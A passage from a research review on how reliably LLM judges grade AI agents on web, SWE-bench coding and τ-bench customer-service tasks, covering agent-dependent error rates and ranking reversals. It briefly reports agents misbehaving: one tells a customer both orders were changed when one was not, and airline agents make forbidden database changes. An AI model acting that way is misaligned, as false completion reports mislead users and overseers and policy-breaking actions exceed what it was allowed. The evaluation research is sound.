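| The agent did only part of the task | 5 | 27 |
| The screen merely looked like the right result | 8 | 17 |

One task was to find the nearest parking lot. The agent opened a parking lot in Google Maps, and the judges accepted it without checking whether another was closer. In another task, the agent typed a note with the right file name and text but never saved it. As with the cereal left in the cart, both attempts came close enough to look finished.

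The Qwen judges also accepted 17 of the 18 failures that the GPT-5 mini judges accepted. A better judge model can remove many false acceptances, but several judges may share those that remain, in which case a vote among them would not help.

An agent that rarely gets stuck may fail mostly in such ways. Counting each agent's failures by kind would test this.

Wang and colleagues also checked how well judges rank agents. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracies ranged from 76% to 91%. They then compared each judge's 24 success rates, one for each agent on each of six source benchmarks, with the rates calculated from human labels. The most accurate judge almost reproduced the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The lowest correlation for any judge was 0.69.

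A judge could rank agents well even if its scores were far too high. One Qwen judge accepted about 40% of failures and was off by 17 points on average, but its rank correlation was 0.92. The 24 true rates range from 14% to 89%, partly because the benchmarks differ, so large errors leave much of the order intact. A high correlation on such data is weak evidence that the judge can order two similar agents on the same tasks.

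Across the 30 judges, precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00), while balanced accuracy was strongly correlated with it (0.87). This supports Collot and colleagues' advice to choose judges by balanced accuracy, at least when the success rates are this far apart.

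## Coding agents checked against software tests

Four web agents were too few to show whether judges are generally more lenient toward stronger agents. Li's main study, with 35 coding agents, is a much better test. The agents' solve rates (the share of the 250 problems on which their patches passed the tests) range from 20.0% to 77.6%.

Li asked the judges whether each patch fixed the problem as the maintainers would expect, whether the tests for it would pass, and whether everything else would keep working. The judges saw only the problem and the patch, and had to predict the test results without running any code.

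| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across agents | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges recognised most successful patches, but two of them also accepted about two thirds of a typical agent's failures. Acceptance of failures varied widely between agents. Gemini accepted 7.5% of one agent's failures and 95% of another's. Small samples can't explain that gap, since even the strongest agent failed 56 problems.

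### Stronger agents' failures

Li calculated how much more often each judge accepted each agent's failed patches than other agents' failed patches on the same problems. This within-task contrast rose with the agent's solve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. Depending on the judge, the contrast was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

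Li had predicted this from the web data before reading any of the coding verdicts. To test whether chance could produce such a correlation, Li randomly reassigned the solve rates among the agents 9,999 times. No reassignment gave an average as high.

Unlike the web judges, the coding judges also recognised stronger agents' successes more often. But their false acceptance rate rose faster, so *J* fell as agents got stronger, with an average correlation of −0.75. The judges were therefore worst at telling success from failure for the agents that developers would most want to compare.

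The within-task contrast should already remove the effect of agents failing on different problems. Li checked this by shuffling each judge's verdicts among patches that addressed the same problem and had the same test result. This preserves each agent's solve rate, the list of problems it failed and the difficulty of judging each problem, but breaks any other link between the verdict and the agent. Over 200 shuffles, the average correlation with solve rate was −0.001 for the contrast on failures and +0.004 for the contrast in *J*. No shuffle gave a result as extreme as the real one, so the mix of problems can't account for the pattern.

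Empty patches are another possible explanation. Some agents submitted nothing, and the judges correctly rejected all 271 of these empty patches. If weak agents do this more often, they'll have a lower false-acceptance rate for a trivial reason. But when Li left out the empty patches, the correlations only weakened to 0.78 for false acceptance and −0.69 for *J*.

These results don't show that an agent's capability itself makes a judge more lenient. Most of the strongest agents use recent models, which may write tidier or more conventional patches whether or not the patches work.

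### The OpenHands follow-up

After finishing the main study, Li repeated the analysis on eight configurations of OpenHands, whose solve rates ranged from 50% to 73%. Li fixed the method before reading the new verdicts, but already knew the first result. The next table gives the rank correlations with solve rate for both groups of agents.

| Judge | mini-SWE-agent, failures | mini-SWE-agent, *J* | OpenHands, failures | OpenHands, *J* |
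|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | −0.78 | 0.91 | −0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | −0.72 | 0.98 | −0.95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.87 | −0.74 | 0.95 | −0.88 |
| Average | 0.82 | −0.75 | 0.94 | −0.94 |

Only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents give a correlation for failures as strong as the one Li found. The result does not depend on any single configuration, since the average correlation for failures stayed above 0.91 whichever one Li left out.

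So the pattern is unlikely to be specific to mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up used the same 250 problems, judges and tests. If a few dozen of those problems have faulty tests that reject correct patches from strong agents, judges that accept those patches would be wrongly marked as mistaken in both groups. The pattern also may not hold for other kinds of programming, since all the problems come from a dozen Python projects. Because the problems are public, the judges may have seen some of them and their official fixes during training.

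The eight configurations also differ in model, computing budget and date, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capability. One submission is labeled with a smaller model than the one listed in its files.

### Failures on problems that other agents solved

Judges accepted fewer failed patches on coding problems that more of the other agents had solved. On web tasks they had accepted more failures when other agents had solved the task, and Li predicted the same for code. As the share of the other 34 agents that solved a problem rises from none to all, acceptance of a failed patch falls by 48 points for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for the agent and the software project roughly halves these figures, but all three intervals still exclude zero.

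One plausible reason is that if most agents can solve a problem, the judge can too, so it will notice when a patch doesn't fix it. On a problem that no agent solves, the judge may not know what a correct fix looks like. Failed web tasks may be different, because a judge can know what the user wanted and still miss that the agent skipped the last click. Some of the problems that no agent solves may also have faulty tests, in which case the judges are right to accept some of the patches that fail them.

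The change of sign affects overall error rates because a strong agent fails mostly on problems that few other agents solve. In the web data, this lowered the strong agent's overall false-acceptance rate and partly hid the judges' leniency toward it. In the coding data, it raises the rate further. For every judge, the correlation between an agent's overall false-acceptance rate and its solve rate is 0.85 to 0.90, slightly higher than the within-task correlation. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule about which tasks are hard to judge for one kind of agent will hold for another.

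### Could the tests be wrong?

All of these error rates are measured against the test results, as if those were always correct. A test that rejects correct patches, like a wrong answer key, can make a judge seem lenient toward strong agents, because more of their rejected patches are actually correct. Neither comparing agents on the same problem nor Li's shuffling check removes this effect.

Many software tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. One problem is to make a diagram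 tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.

The flawed problems from this audit make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. If they are spread evenly, Li's sample of 250 problems would contain 41 of them. The strongest agent failed only 56 problems, so flawed tests could be involved in most of its failures, although an agent can also write a wrong patch for a problem with a flawed test. Some models pass flawed tests because they have memorized the official fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that parameter from the project's later release notes.

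Li examined this objection by using another model, GPT-5.5, as an adjudicator. It received the problem, the candidate patch, and the maintainers' fix and test changes, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. It reviewed 489 patches, drawn mainly from cases where most judges disagreed with the tests.

| Patches | Adjudicator disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, but most judges accepted | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
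| Passed the tests, but most judges rejected | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, and all judges rejected | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, and all judges accepted | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

According to the adjudicator, almost a quarter of the failures that most judges accepted were correct patches. In 18 of those 41 cases, it noted that the tests required details that the problem description didn't give. The judges' actual false-acceptance rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones. More surprisingly, the figure for rejected successes suggests that about half of these apparent false rejections may have been right.

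However, the adjudicator did not disagree with the tests more often about strong agents' accepted failures, which is the comparison that matters for the capability pattern. The rank correlation between an agent's solve rate and the share of its accepted failures that the adjudicator considered correct was −0.003. When Li used the adjudicator's answers to adjust each agent's overall error rates, average false acceptance fell by only 2 to 4 points. Its correlation with solve rate also changed little, staying at 0.89 for Gemini and falling from 0.85 to 0.81 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.90 to 0.89 for GPT-6 Sol.

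A made-up example shows how much mislabelling would have to differ between agents to explain a gap in false-acceptance rates. Suppose a judge accepts 75 of a strong agent's 100 failures and 50 of a weak agent's 100 failures. If 23.4% of the accepted failures are really successes for both agents, the true false-acceptance rates are about 70% and 43%, so the gap is as large as before. To close it, about 74% of the strong agent's accepted failures would have to be successes while the weak agent's share stayed at 23.4%. The adjudicator should have noticed a difference that large, even with only five accepted failures per agent.

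The weakness of this reply is that GPT-5.5 is itself a language model. If strong agents make mistakes that language models tend to overlook, GPT-5.5 may overlook them too, even with the official fix to compare against. It may also reject correct patches because they differ from that fix. Because its accuracy as an adjudicator is unknown, its verdicts can't firmly limit how much of the pattern comes from mislabelled patches.

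In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed AI-written patches without being told where they came from. The patches included 31 that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of these problems. This suggests that mislabelled failures are uncommon overall, but they are probably concentrated among the failures that look right to a judge. The review also can't settle the objection, which is about a difference between models, because METR notes that the sample is too small to estimate a separate rate for each model.

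Human reviewers would have to check the failed patches that the judge accepted from strong and weak agents on the same problems, without knowing which agent wrote each one. Li prepared the 489 patches for two reviewers, who could do this.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too weak. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed when they fixed the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the projects' tests on the successful patches from three tools and found that 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test.

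In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further by having a language model produce wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then writing new tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had 11,041 patches that passed the existing tests, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of them. In one problem, the patch has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches that would crash on a numeric password had passed.

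As a result, the leading agent fell to fifth place and the second-placed agent took the lead.

| Agent | Solved, original tests | Solved, stronger tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 points |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 points |

A lead of 1.4 points became a deficit of 3.2. Tests can therefore have differential error, just as a judge can. Yu and colleagues also had to correct their new tests on 53 of the 500 problems, because those tests were too closely tied to the official fix. An earlier effort, *UTBoost* (2025), found far fewer wrong patches but still reports changes to 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. In one case, the new results turned a 0.8-point lead for first place into a tie.

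This kind of mislabelling mostly affects the judges' false-rejection rates, because a judge that rejects a wrong patch is counted as wrong if the patch passed the tests. It may also hide false acceptances, since accepting such a patch isn't recorded as an error.

Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems in several programming languages. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of those problems are also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

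### Release decisions

Despite these reservations, the tests can be used to check how often a judge would have led a developer to a different decision. Li compared 20 pairs, each with an earlier and a later configuration from the same product line, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or the same model with an older and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. With three judges, this gives 60 comparisons. Li counted a result as an improvement if the 95% interval for the difference in success rates lay entirely above zero.

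| | Tests show an improvement | Tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge shows an improvement | 24 | 8 |
| Judge is inconclusive | 3 | 25 |

Neither the tests nor the judges showed a clear decline in any pair. The worrying cases are the eight in which a judge declared the new version an upgrade but the test results weren't enough to establish that. In six of them, the new version scored higher on the tests and may really be better. In the other two, it scored slightly lower.

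Those two concern the same pair of versions. The old version is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier release of mini-SWE-agent, and the new one is the same model on a newer release with its effort setting on "high". By the tests, the new version solved 18 problems that the old one had failed and failed 19 that the old one had solved, a change of −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4). The estimated gain was 8.0 points (2.0 to 14.4) with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 (3.2 to 16.0) with GPT-6 Sol. A developer relying on either judge would have confidently concluded that the change had helped.

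This happened even though the judges rank the 35 agents quite well. Kendall's rank correlation between the judges' order and the tests' order is 0.71 to 0.79, which means roughly 86% to 90% of all pairs of agents are in the same order in both. But most of those pairs differ widely in solve rate, some by more than 50 points, whereas half of the 20 version pairs differ by less than 5 points.

When agents are this close, the tests often can't rank them either. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbouring entries at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that the results on all 500 problems could not separate the agents in any pair. The first two agents had each solved 396 problems. Inconclusive test results are therefore common and aren't evidence that an upgrade failed. The eight cases show that the judges were more confident than the test results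 justify.

### Why the judges disagreed with the tests so rarely

The judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons, or 18.3%. Li then simulated judges by shuffling the verdicts on each problem between agents, so that errors no longer depended on which agent wrote the patch. The simulated judges disagreed with the tests more often, in 32.7% of comparisons.

Unequal error rates thus seem to have reduced disagreement, as they did for the web agents. This is because a judge with equal error rates shrinks a true gain to *J* times its size, and the real judges' typical *J* on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38. MiniMax M2.5 solved 16 percentage points more of the problems than its predecessor, M2, but a judge with equal error rates and a *J* of 0.30 would report a gain of only 4.8 points. With 250 problems, the margin of error is around 6 points, so such a judge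 would usually miss even this improvement. The tests show a clear improvement in 9 of the 20 pairs, so there were 27 chances for a judge to miss one.

The real judges missed only three because they were more lenient toward the newer version's failures. Averaged over the 60 comparisons, the newer version's true gain was about 6 points. Shrinkage alone would have cut that gain to about 2 points. The unequal error rates added 6.8 points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.7), bringing the judged gain to almost 9.

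Two large errors in opposite directions therefore left an average comparison error of only +2.8 points. They cancel only when the newer version is better. When it isn't, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, there is no true gain to shrink, so the leniency produces a false improvement. A count of disagreements treats missed and false improvements as equally bad, but a team that releases a new version whenever the judge favours it should worry more about false ones.

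The unequal errors were also too common to be due to chance. After correcting for the number of statistical tests, Li found a clear differential component in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%), compared with about 1% in the simulations. Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only some of the patches, also showed differential error and disagreed with the software tests on 6 of the 20 pairs.

### An earlier reversal among coding agents

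None of Li's coding judges confidently put the worse version first. A much larger reversal appears in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, an earlier paper by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024). They gave three coding agents 55 tasks, such as building a small machine-learning program, and divided the tasks into 365 requirements. All three agents used GPT-4o. Three experts checked each requirement separately, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

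The next table compares the experts' results with those of a language-model judge that had no record of the agents' steps. The two error rates follow from the published scores and agreement rates.

| Agent | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 12.6% | 75% | 2% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 11.5% | 83% | 7% |
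| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 19.4% | 42% | 8% |

The experts ranked MetaGPT last by more than 20 points, but the judge ranked it first, mainly because the judge recognised more than half of MetaGPT's successes and missed most of those of the two better agents. Leniency toward failures contributed little. Li's coding judges mostly favoured the stronger agent, but a judge that misses successes can favour the weaker one.

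When Zhuge and colleagues gave the judge records of the agents' steps, its scores became 38.8% for GPT-Pilot, 43.2% for OpenHands and 28.7% for MetaGPT. The judge now correctly ranked MetaGPT last, but it still reversed GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, which the experts had nearly tied. A more elaborate judge, which could find and open the relevant files, ranked all three correctly even without those records.

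Adding the records left the judge's average agreement with the experts at 70%, so the average would not have revealed the improvement. Without the records, agreement ranged from 60% for OpenHands to 84% for MetaGPT, and with them it was between 69% and 72% for every agent. The judge made about as many mistakes as before, but they were no longer mainly in grading the two better agents.

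## Customer-service agents checked against recorded outcomes

Li found a confident reversal among customer-service agents, in which the judge, GPT-6 Sol, ranked the worse agent first. The two agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled 108 retail and 47 airline tasks from τ-bench. The reference label is the benchmark's reward, which is based on the final database and the agent's replies.

According to the recorded outcomes, GPT-4o succeeded in 62% of its retail attempts and Claude in 71%, so GPT-4o was 9.0 points behind (95% interval 2.5 to 16.0). The verdicts from the AI judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead (11.8 to 24.1). A developer who relied on those verdicts would have chosen the agent that completed fewer tasks, and the choice would have seemed to have strong statistical support.

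The other three judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, leaned the other way. All three put Claude ahead in retail, but by 11.3 to 21.1 points. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o was only 2.1 points behind by the reference label, a gap well within chance, but Opus 5.5 put it 12.2 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero (1.6 to 23.4).

Li found differential error for all four judges, using a test that resamples whole tasks because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. The three judges that favoured Claude accepted its failures much more often than GPT-4o's. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, mostly erred by rejecting successes. Averaged over the two agents, it rejected 79% of successes and accepted only 7% of failures. It recognised Claude's successes 22.8 percentage points less often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks.

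GPT-6 Sol's *J* in retail was only 0.11. If its error rates had been the same for both agents, it would have shrunk the 9-point gap between them to about 1 point, so even a small difference in error rates could reverse their order.

### The same-turn rule

The τ-bench policies forbid the agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. For example, an agent breaks this rule if it writes "Let me look up your order" and looks it up in the same turn. Claude broke the rule constantly, and GPT-4o did so much less. The numbers of successful conversations in the next table are calculated from the published success rates.

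| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Successful retail conversations that break the rule | 100% | 43% |
| Violations per successful retail conversation | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Successful conversations, retail and airline | 391 | 348 |
| Of these, rejected by GPT-6 Sol | 350 (90%) | 236 (68%) |
| Rejections that cite the rule | 111 | 0 |

The rule against sending a message in the same turn as a tool call has no effect on the reward, because breaking it leaves no trace in the database. Yao and colleagues built some of the policy into the tools, so an agent that tries to charge an unknown payment method gets an error message. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many bags a customer can check for free, but mistakes with those rules usually show up in the database.

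The rule could account for the whole difference in how often GPT-6 Sol recognised the two agents' successes. If GPT-6 Sol had accepted the 111 conversations in which it cited the rule, it would have rejected 61% of Claude's successes, less than the 68% it rejected for GPT-4o. This assumes it had no other reason to reject those 111. But the rule may also have influenced rejections that don't mention it.

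Li looked for the cause after seeing the reversal, and found the relevant rejections by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. A judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. A direct test would delete the rule from the judge's copy of the policy and have the judge regrade the same conversations.

### A wrong verdict or a stricter standard

Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what counts as success. If success means the customer gets the right refund or exchange and the right information, the judge was wrong and its ranking is useless. Most customers presumably don't care whether "Let me look up your order" arrives before the lookup or with it.

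But Li's prompt instructed the judges to count a conversation as successful only if the agent followed the policy. By that standard, taken literally, none of Claude's conversations succeeded. GPT-4o kept to the rule in 57% of its successful retail conversations, so its success rate by the stricter standard would be at most 0.57 × 62%, or about 35%. GPT-4o would then be the better agent, and the three judges that preferred Claude would be wrong.

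However, GPT-6 Sol applied the stricter standard inconsistently. It accepted about 41 of Claude's successful conversations, although all of them broke the rule. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations, although many of those broke it too. It may have detected only frequent violations. The reversal therefore seems to come partly from a real difference in what the judge was asked to measure and partly from its uneven enforcement of the rule.

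Li concludes that the developer has to choose the standard before trying to correct the judge. The reference label should include the same-turn rule if the rule matters, and the judge's instructions should omit it if it doesn't. In either case, a habit unrelated to an agent's ability to complete tasks can make a judge's error rates differ between agents.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that giving a strong judge the policy document can make it much stricter. Two people labelled 120 of the study's τ²-bench conversations, which had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents, for task success, policy compliance and whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone. Of the 55 conversations labelled correct in all three respects, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 11 without the policy and 40 with it.

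The human labels leave some doubt about whether those rejections were wrong. The two annotators at first agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of conversations. They then decided to judge compliance by the final state and overlook missteps that the agent had corrected, and their agreement rose to 74%. Some of the 40 rejected conversations may therefore contain procedural violations that the annotators chose to overlook. Because agreement was low, replacing the database label with a human verdict on policy compliance would also introduce a good deal of new error.

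### What judges and outcome checks miss

The same study includes an example of a judge being too lenient. An airline agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. A GPT-4.1-mini judge accepted this, but the database check rejected it because the reservation should still have existed.

Over all 2,160 conversations, that judge accepted 92% of the failures recorded by the database check and rejected 1.5% of the successes, which gives a *J* of about 0.06. The human annotators found 11 forbidden database changes in their sample. The GPT-4.1-mini judge accepted all 11, and a GPT-4.1 judge that saw the full conversations accepted 9. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6 without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also made the many false rejections described above.

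A simple rule with no language model also caught all 11. It checks whether the task calls for a database change and whether the agent made one. But it doesn't check whether that change was correct, and it missed 25 cases in which the agent made a change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

The database check also has errors. After weighting the sample to represent all the conversations, Im found that the check agreed with the human labels on task success about 82% of the time. In 11% of conversations it recorded a failure where the humans saw a success, and in 7% the reverse. Im was one of the two annotators, so an independent review would be useful.

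A judge that misses every forbidden change can still compare two agents fairly accurately if they make such changes at similar rates. Without added safeguards, GPT-4.1 made forbidden changes in 18.0% of its airline conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 20.7%. A judge that accepted all of these changes but made no other errors would score both agents about 20 points too high, but would misstate the difference between them by less than 3 points. The difference would be far less accurate if one of these agents were compared with an agent that hardly ever makes forbidden changes.

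A judge's verdict may also not reflect what the judge detected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated test conversations to examine a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check flagged nothing.

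In 125 of a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the step in which the customer confirms the order. But the model could score the agent only on understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one of these conversations, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed the order anyway, which should have prompted the agent to check the cart.

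None of the 125 notes led to a failed check, because the software that issued the final verdict did not use the model's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues studied a single agent, so their results can't show whether error rates differ between agents. But a check like this would give two versions of the agent the same perfect score even if one made twice as many mistakes with the cart.

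### Close and distant pairs of agents

Two agents on τ-bench are too few to show how often a judge ranks agents in the wrong order. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents, built on models from six providers, on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Most of the models appear at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customer.

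The judges read each full conversation, including the tool calls, and scored it from 1 to 7. Their instructions put policy compliance first, then task completion, efficiency and professionalism. The reference was the benchmark's recorded reward. Fixed rules determine the reward for airline tasks. For retail tasks, a language model also checks some statements, but these checks changed the outcome in only 4.5% of the runs where they applied.

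Ranking the agents by average score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The correlation was 0.93 when GPT-5.4 played the customer instead. But as with the phone agents, these agents' success rates were far apart, from 28% to 87%.

| Difference in reward | Pairs of agents | Judge prefers the agent with the lower reward |
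|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | 87 | 31% |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 0.9% |

For pairs less than 5 points apart, the figure was 45%, little better than chance. The 31% is uncertain (95% interval 11.6% to 50.0%) because the 25 agents come from only 13 models. The other judges also did poorly on close pairs, with 30% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5.5. Among the 11 best agents, no judge's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the reward.

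This shows that the judges can't reliably order agents that are close together. It doesn't by itself show that their error rates differ between agents, because a judge with the same error rates for every agent would produce a similar pattern. Suppose two agents succeed on 80% and 75% of tasks, and a judge accepts 40% of failures and rejects 10% of successes for both. Their expected scores from the judge are 80% and 77.5%. With 150 conversations per agent, roughly the number in this study, the standard error of the difference is almost 5 points if the two sets of results are independent. The judge would then rank the weaker agent higher about 30% of the time. If the weaker agent succeeded on only 50% of tasks, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

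The recorded outcomes used as the reference are noisy too. The strongest agents' success rates have standard errors of about 3 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4 points. In some close pairs, the agent with the lower recorded reward may be the better one.

Bodhwani and colleagues argue that a noisy reference can't be the main cause, because the five scoring methods they compared often disagreed with it on different pairs. Sixty of the close pairs were reversed by at least one method, but only 4 were reversed by all five. This is evidence against blaming the reference alone, but it doesn't rule out random errors by each judge, which would also affect different pairs. Showing that a judge's error rates depend on the agent would require comparing its errors on different agents within the same task.

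Some individual results do suggest that more than chance is involved.

| Agent | Success rate | Rank by reward | Rank by Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.4's success rate was 10 points lower. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance for one pair chosen in advance, but it is less surprising among 300 pairs. Family preference can't explain the Claude judge's ranking, because that judge put the three OpenAI agents first even though it graded Claude agents relatively generously.

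Another possible explanation is the judges' instructions, which required the agent to make only one tool call per turn and to get explicit confirmation before changing the database. If the OpenAI agents followed these procedures more closely, the judges would prefer them even when they completed fewer tasks, much as GPT-6 Sol preferred GPT-4o on τ-bench. Counting each agent's violations, as Li did, would test this explanation.

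### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often check an automatic judge against ratings of customer satisfaction. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate satisfaction in 150 τ²-bench conversations from 1 to 7, and found that the ratings carried almost no information about success. Among the 40 conversations that averaged 5 or higher, 23 (57.5%) had failed, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample.

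If a rating of at least 5 counts as accepting the conversation, the raters accepted 23 of 86 failures and 17 of 64 successes, about 27% of each, so their *J* was about zero. The policy-aware judge had a much higher *J* on the 25 agents, about 0.33, but those conversations were different and easier.

In one example, a customer wanted to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple polyester V-neck. The agent left one of the orders unchanged but reported that it had completed both modifications. The raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5, and the judge, which could see the tool calls, gave it 7 out of 7.

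The raters saw only the messages between the agent and the customer, so they could not have known about the missing change. Their instructions also asked them to rate how it felt to be served, and warned that an agent can be great to deal with without solving the problem. The result therefore shows that ratings collected at the end of a conversation are a poor substitute for checking the outcome, but not that real customers would stay satisfied once the wrong T-shirt arrived.

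The sample included conversations by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Bodhwani and colleagues had handicapped by cutting it off after six steps. It completed none of its tasks but got an average rating of 4.6, while the three versions with the most cautious settings and no step limit averaged between 3.2 and 4.2. Each average comes from only about a dozen conversations.

Satisfaction can also differ greatly between agents that succeed equally often. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model rate all 25 agents from the customer's point of view, without showing it the tool calls.

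| Agent | Success rate | Satisfaction, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, temperature 0.7 | 37% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.6 |

Llama and Qwen completed about the same share of tasks, but their satisfaction scores differ by almost 3 points. Qwen's score is the same as GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 completed twice as many tasks. A company choosing between Qwen and GPT-5.4 based on these scores would see no reason to prefer either.

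## Reusing a judge's measured accuracy on a new agent, and auditing instead

Developers often check a judge against labels once, on trajectories they already have, and then use it to grade later agents. Some also use the measured error rates to correct each new agent's score. Both practices assume that the judge errs at the same rates on the new agent as on the old ones. In one of Fiedler's tests on exam questions, such a correction widened a false lead. Li tested the correction on agents.

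For each pair of agents, Li measured the judge's error rates on one agent and used them to correct the other agent's judged success rate. Li then compared the resulting gap between the two agents' success rates with the gap calculated from reference labels. The next table gives the average absolute error in this gap, in percentage points. The uncorrected figures for customer service are calculated from the published ratios.

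| Agents | Uncorrected | Corrected | Comparisons made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, three judges | 3.8 | 19.5 | 59 of 60 |
| Web, 15 evaluators | 4.3 | 6.7 | 105 of 180 |
| Airline customer service, four judges | about 7 | 28 | 8 of 8 |
| Retail customer service, four judges | about 11 | 46 | 8 of 8 |

The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how the coding errors became so large. According to the tests, the old version solved 71.2% of the problems and the new one 70.8%, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points. The correction divides that gain by the judge's *J* on the old version. If *J* were 0.30, the gain would become 26.7 points and the new version's corrected success rate would be about 98%. If *J* were 0.25, the corrected rate would be 103%, which is impossible. Li had to truncate impossible rates in 35% of the coding comparisons. In the rest, the correction still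 made the error about five times as large.

The correction removes the shrinkage that had offset the judges' leniency toward newer versions, but it keeps the 6.8 points that this leniency added on average and divides them by *J*. The judges' median *J* on these pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.38, so the 6.8 points become 18 to 36.

Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, another analysis of the web data that measured a judge's error rates on three of the agents and used them to correct the fourth agent's success rate. The corrected rate ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high, depending on the judge and the agent.

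Bodhwani and colleagues had a similar problem when they used human ratings to adjust a judge's scores for different types of simulated customer, such as impatient or skeptical ones. The adjustment raised the scores' rank correlation with recorded outcomes from 0.71 to 0.80. But the correlation was only 0.68, lower than with no adjustment, for a type of customer they had left out of the fitting.

### Unequal error rates or noise?

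A correction can make a comparison worse even if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, because dividing by a small *J* also magnifies random error. Li checked how stable the coding corrections were by repeatedly resampling the tasks. In 24.6% of the resamples, *J* was zero or negative for at least one old version, so the correction could not be used.

To measure the damage from noise alone, Li simulated two kinds of judge whose errors don't depend on the agent. One was made by shuffling the real judge's verdicts within each task, as already described. The other drew each verdict at random using the real judge's overall error rates. The next table shows the average error after correction divided by the average error before it, so a figure above 1 means the correction increased the average error.

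| Agents | Real judges | Simulated, verdicts shuffled within tasks | Simulated, overall error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
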